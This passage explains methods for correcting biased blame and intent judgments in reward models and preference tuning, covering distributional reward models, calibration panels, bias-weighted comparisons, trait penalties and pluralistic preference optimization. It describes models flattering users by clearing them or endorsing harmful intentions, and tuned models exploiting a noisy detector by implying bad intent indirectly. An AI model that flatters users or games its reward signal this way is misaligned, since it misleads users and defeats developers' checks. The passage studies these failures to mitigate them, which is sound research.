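A developer could reduce the outcome effect by giving jury seats to annotators who showed little of it on matched scenarios. There may be too few people who show little of the Knobe effect to do the same for it. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their median protects against errors about a few jurors but works less well against systematic errors that affect most of them.

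Distributional reward models record that a judgment is contested without asking who contests it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, start from a flaw in ordinary reward learning. It ranks answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons an answer would win, so a large group's mild preference can outweigh a small group's strong one. Their alternative learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer:

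$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To summarize a dataset, they calculate how much of the variation in reward comes from the answers themselves:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(\mu)}{\text{Var}(\mu) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

On hh-rlhf, this was 0.89 for the helpful subset, 0.77 for the harmless subset and 0.53 for the two combined. Annotators had different instructions for the two subsets, and the model never saw those instructions, which is consistent with the drop. A dataset might show a similar drop if half its annotators count foresight as intent and half don't.

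The spread can also guide the choice of answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by a point near the bottom of its distribution instead of by its mean. In one version, this cut the share of trick prompts on which the reward model preferred a harmful answer from 32 to 13 percent, without reducing accuracy on ordinary helpfulness. Applied to blame, the same method would tend to favor a noncommittal answer whenever an accusation is disputed, even if the accusation is true.

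Comparisons alone don't determine the spread, however. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out, multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number changes none of the predicted choices. They prove that two extra labels per answer are enough to fix both quantities: whether its quality passes a low threshold $\tau_1$ and whether it passes a higher one, $\tau_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the normal scores for the shares of people who say yes, then

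$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2} \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

If 69 percent of people rate an answer above a threshold of 0 and 31 percent rate it above a threshold of 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1. Shares of 60 and 40 percent give the same mean but a standard deviation of about 2, so people disagree more about that answer. In experiments with real preference data, Fang and colleagues took the threshold labels from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, which may have biases of their own.

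A normal curve has one peak, so it can't represent two opposed groups of annotators. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses a more flexible distribution, and the predicted distributions more often had several peaks when human ratings were more divided. None of these methods can detect an asymmetry that annotators share. If nearly every annotator calls the chairman's harm intentional, the reward model will predict that judgment with high confidence.

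### Calibrating against an agreed standard

A developer can measure a shared slant by mixing matched scenarios into the ordinary work and comparing the labels with an agreed answer. For blame, the answer could come from a panel that applies the written guidelines with the ending hidden. Take the invented ratings for the welding story, and suppose the panel gives Jenny 3.0 when she didn't mean to burn her partner and 6.0 when she did:

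| Version | Annotators' mean | Agreed standard | Slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmeant, burned | 3.4 | 3.0 | +0.4 |
| Unmeant, not burned | 2.6 | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| Meant, burned | 6.2 | 6.0 | +0.2 |
| Meant, not burned | 5.2 | 6.0 | −0.8 |

The corrected rating is the original minus the slant for that kind of case. An ordinary accident rated 4.1 becomes 3.7, and an equally careless near miss rated 3.3 also becomes 3.7. Without the panel, the developer would know that ratings for the two endings differ by 0.8 points, but not whether annotators are too harsh after accidents or too lenient after near misses.

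Using one correction for every bad ending would be a mistake. Subtracting 0.4 from the deliberate burn's blame score would lower it to 5.8, below the agreed 6.0, and correcting for a larger slant would understate the blame for malice even more.

Labels with two options need the same subtraction in log-odds. In the earlier test with matched answers, annotators chose "intentional" 66 percent of the time for the harmful side effect. If a panel applying the definition chooses it 20 percent of the time, the slant is

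$$\ln\frac{0.66}{0.34} - \ln\frac{0.20}{0.80} = 0.66 + 1.39 = 2.05$$

For an ordinary pair about a harmful side effect, the correction lowers the share of "intentional" choices from 80 to 34 percent, which reverses the preference. That may be right if the person only foresaw the harm. But applying the same correction to a case of deliberate sabotage lowers the share from 95 to 71 percent, so the training data understates obvious malice.

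Calibration therefore depends on sorting the ordinary cases correctly, which requires judging intent, the point in dispute. Someone who hasn't seen how each case ends should do the sorting. Calibration also assumes that the panel's standard is right and that annotators treat the matched scenarios like any other item.

The correction also requires a precise estimate of the slant. With 50 ratings per version and a standard deviation of 1.8, each slant in the table has a margin of error of about 0.5, larger than the 0.4 to be removed from the accidents. Reducing the margin to 0.1 takes about 1,250 ratings per version, preferably spread over many stories. An error in the estimate shifts every corrected label of that kind in the same direction, so collecting more ordinary labels won't average it out.

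### Giving less weight to choices that look biased

Instead of changing labels, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, change how much each one counts. The Bradley-Terry formula can include a rationality parameter, $w$, for how reliably people choose the better answer:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(w\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

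Developers usually give every comparison the same value. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate the probability $D$ that the *chosen* answer reflects a cognitive bias, then set

$$w = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big)$$

The threshold $\theta$ and steepness $k$ come from a search on validation data. For example, with $\theta$ = 0.5 and $k$ = 10, a choice that is probably biased ($D$ = 0.9) gets a weight of 0.02, and one that probably isn't ($D$ = 0.1) gets 0.98.

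They tested this on the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, with simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A model tuned with the varying weights chose the unbiased answer 67.6 percent of the time, and its score on TruthfulQA barely changed. The untuned model chose the unbiased answer 42.4 percent of the time, and models tuned with fixed weights chose it about 1.7 percent of the time. The method needs only modest extra computation, since the judge only has to compare each pair in both orders.

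The results depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. The share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85 percent accuracy, but by at most one point for the four where it was close to guessing. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labeled examples of each bias to correct cases where the judge's scores pointed the wrong way.

This method will probably help less when nearly everyone shares the bias. At the start of training, when two answers have equal rewards, each recorded choice pushes the rewards apart in proportion to its weight. With three biased choices for every unbiased one, the unbiased answer gains only if the unbiased choice has more than three times the weight of each biased choice. If all the annotators make the biased choice, lower weights only leave the reward model nearer to where it started.

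Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a model overrule people's stated preferences. They defend the method by limiting it to situations where experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That defense works better for outcome-driven blame, which most people reject once they see it, than for the Knobe effect, which may not be an error. A judge that treats every accusation as biased would also discard the accurate ones, and the tuned model could learn to excuse real malice.

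### Penalizing the trait

Shapira and colleagues leave the preference data alone and subtract a penalty from the reward during tuning:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(y) = r(y) - \lambda A(y)$$

$A(y)$ is 1 if the answer has the unwanted trait and 0 otherwise. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps tuning from making the trait more common:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

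Here $\beta$ is the strength of optimization, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights $e^{\beta r}$ of the starting model's answers with and without the trait. If every answer with the trait has a reward advantage of 0.41, the penalty is also 0.41. Without the penalty, tuning at strength 5 would raise the trait's share from 50 to 88 percent. With it, the share stays at 50 percent. Of all the tuned models that keep the trait's share at its starting level, the corrected model is the closest to the one that tuning would have produced without the penalty.

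Shapira and colleagues also propose a single penalty that holds the trait steady on average, because calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. They didn't test either penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score from the reward when choosing the best of several answers.

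For blame, the penalty has to apply only where the accusation is unjustified. Suppose the starting model recognizes deliberate sabotage in only half its answers to prompts that describe it. A penalty that covers those prompts would stop tuning from raising that share.

Penalizing one answer doesn't remove an asymmetry between two situations, either. In the earlier example, tuning raised the share of "intentional" answers from 50 to 96.5 percent for harmful side effects and lowered it to 11.6 percent for helpful ones. The penalty would return the first figure to 50 but leave the second at 11.6, so a gap of 38 points would remain. The developer would also need to penalize "not intentional" for the helpful version. Any asymmetry in the starting model would still remain, because the method only prevents tuning from increasing it.

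The detector that supplies $A$ has to score every answer the model produces during training. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector is noisy and optimization may exploit its mistakes. For example, a model penalized for writing "he did it on purpose" might learn to imply bad intent instead, by writing "you have to wonder why he never called."

### Training on other people's objections

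Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, address the leniency that models show towards users who describe their own conflicts. Their method, published in October 2026, builds preference pairs without human labels:

1. A frozen copy of the model lists the people the user's conduct affects and keeps the three most relevant.
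2. The model being trained writes ten answers, some of them from those people's viewpoints.
3. The frozen copy classifies each answer as endorsing or criticizing the user, then decides whether each of the three people, and the user, would veto it.
4. An answer that nobody vetoes becomes the preferred one in a pair with an answer that somebody vetoes.

The model then trains on the preferred answers $y_w$ and rejected answers $y_l$ by minimizing

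$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right) - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\ln \pi(y_w)$$

The first part is DPO. The second, with weight $\alpha$, directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, adjusted for its length $|y_w|$. The process runs for three rounds.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried it on four model families:

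| Test | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from people's endorsement rate on general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points | 0 |
| Endorses a stated intention to do harm | 34.4% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Clears a user whom r/AmITheAsshole had blamed | 75.0% | 34.1% | 0% |
| Clears both sides of the same conflict | 62.9% | 26.6% | 0% |

The method is demanding, since each prompt requires ten answers and up to 40 veto decisions in every round. But the pairs can be reused. Data generated by an 8-billion-parameter model also reduced sycophancy in a model four times its size.

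Overcorrection is a danger. On the forum posts, the trained model more often blamed authors whom the forum had cleared, though its verdicts were more accurate overall than the alternatives. On general advice, the share of Qwen3-8B's clear verdicts that endorsed the user fell with each round, from 83 to 70 to 45 percent, with no sign of leveling off. People endorsed the user about half the time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used separate human answers to choose settings that stopped the decline near that figure, so the method needs some human standard even though its preference pairs are built without one.

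The vetoes could also protect a wrongdoer. If a colleague did sabotage the user, a simulation of that colleague might veto any answer that takes the user's side. The method checks only whether an answer endorses or criticizes the user, so it wouldn't directly stop a model from inventing a bad motive for someone else.

### Testing for overcorrection

Any of these corrections can narrow an asymmetry by making the model reluctant to blame anyone. A test set should therefore include cases in which the harm was plainly the aim. Here are invented results for two corrections:

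| Share of answers that say "intentional" | Before | Correction A | Correction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm was the aim | 95% | 93% | 62% |
| Harm foreseen, not the aim | 70% | 30% | 20% |
| Help foreseen, not the aim | 25% | 26% | 10% |

Both corrections reduce the gap between harmful and helpful side effects, from 45 points to 4 with the first and 10 with the second. But the second also leads the model to excuse more than a third of deliberate harms. A developer who compared only the gaps would miss this and judge both corrections fairly successful.

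The test should also include cases involving innocent people, especially after a method like pluralistic preference optimization that makes a model more critical. For example, the developer could require in advance that the model recognize at least 90 percent of deliberate harms and blame no more than 5 percent of people who acted with reasonable care. Checks of general ability should report each benchmark separately, because a steady average can hide a large loss on one of them, as with layer patching.
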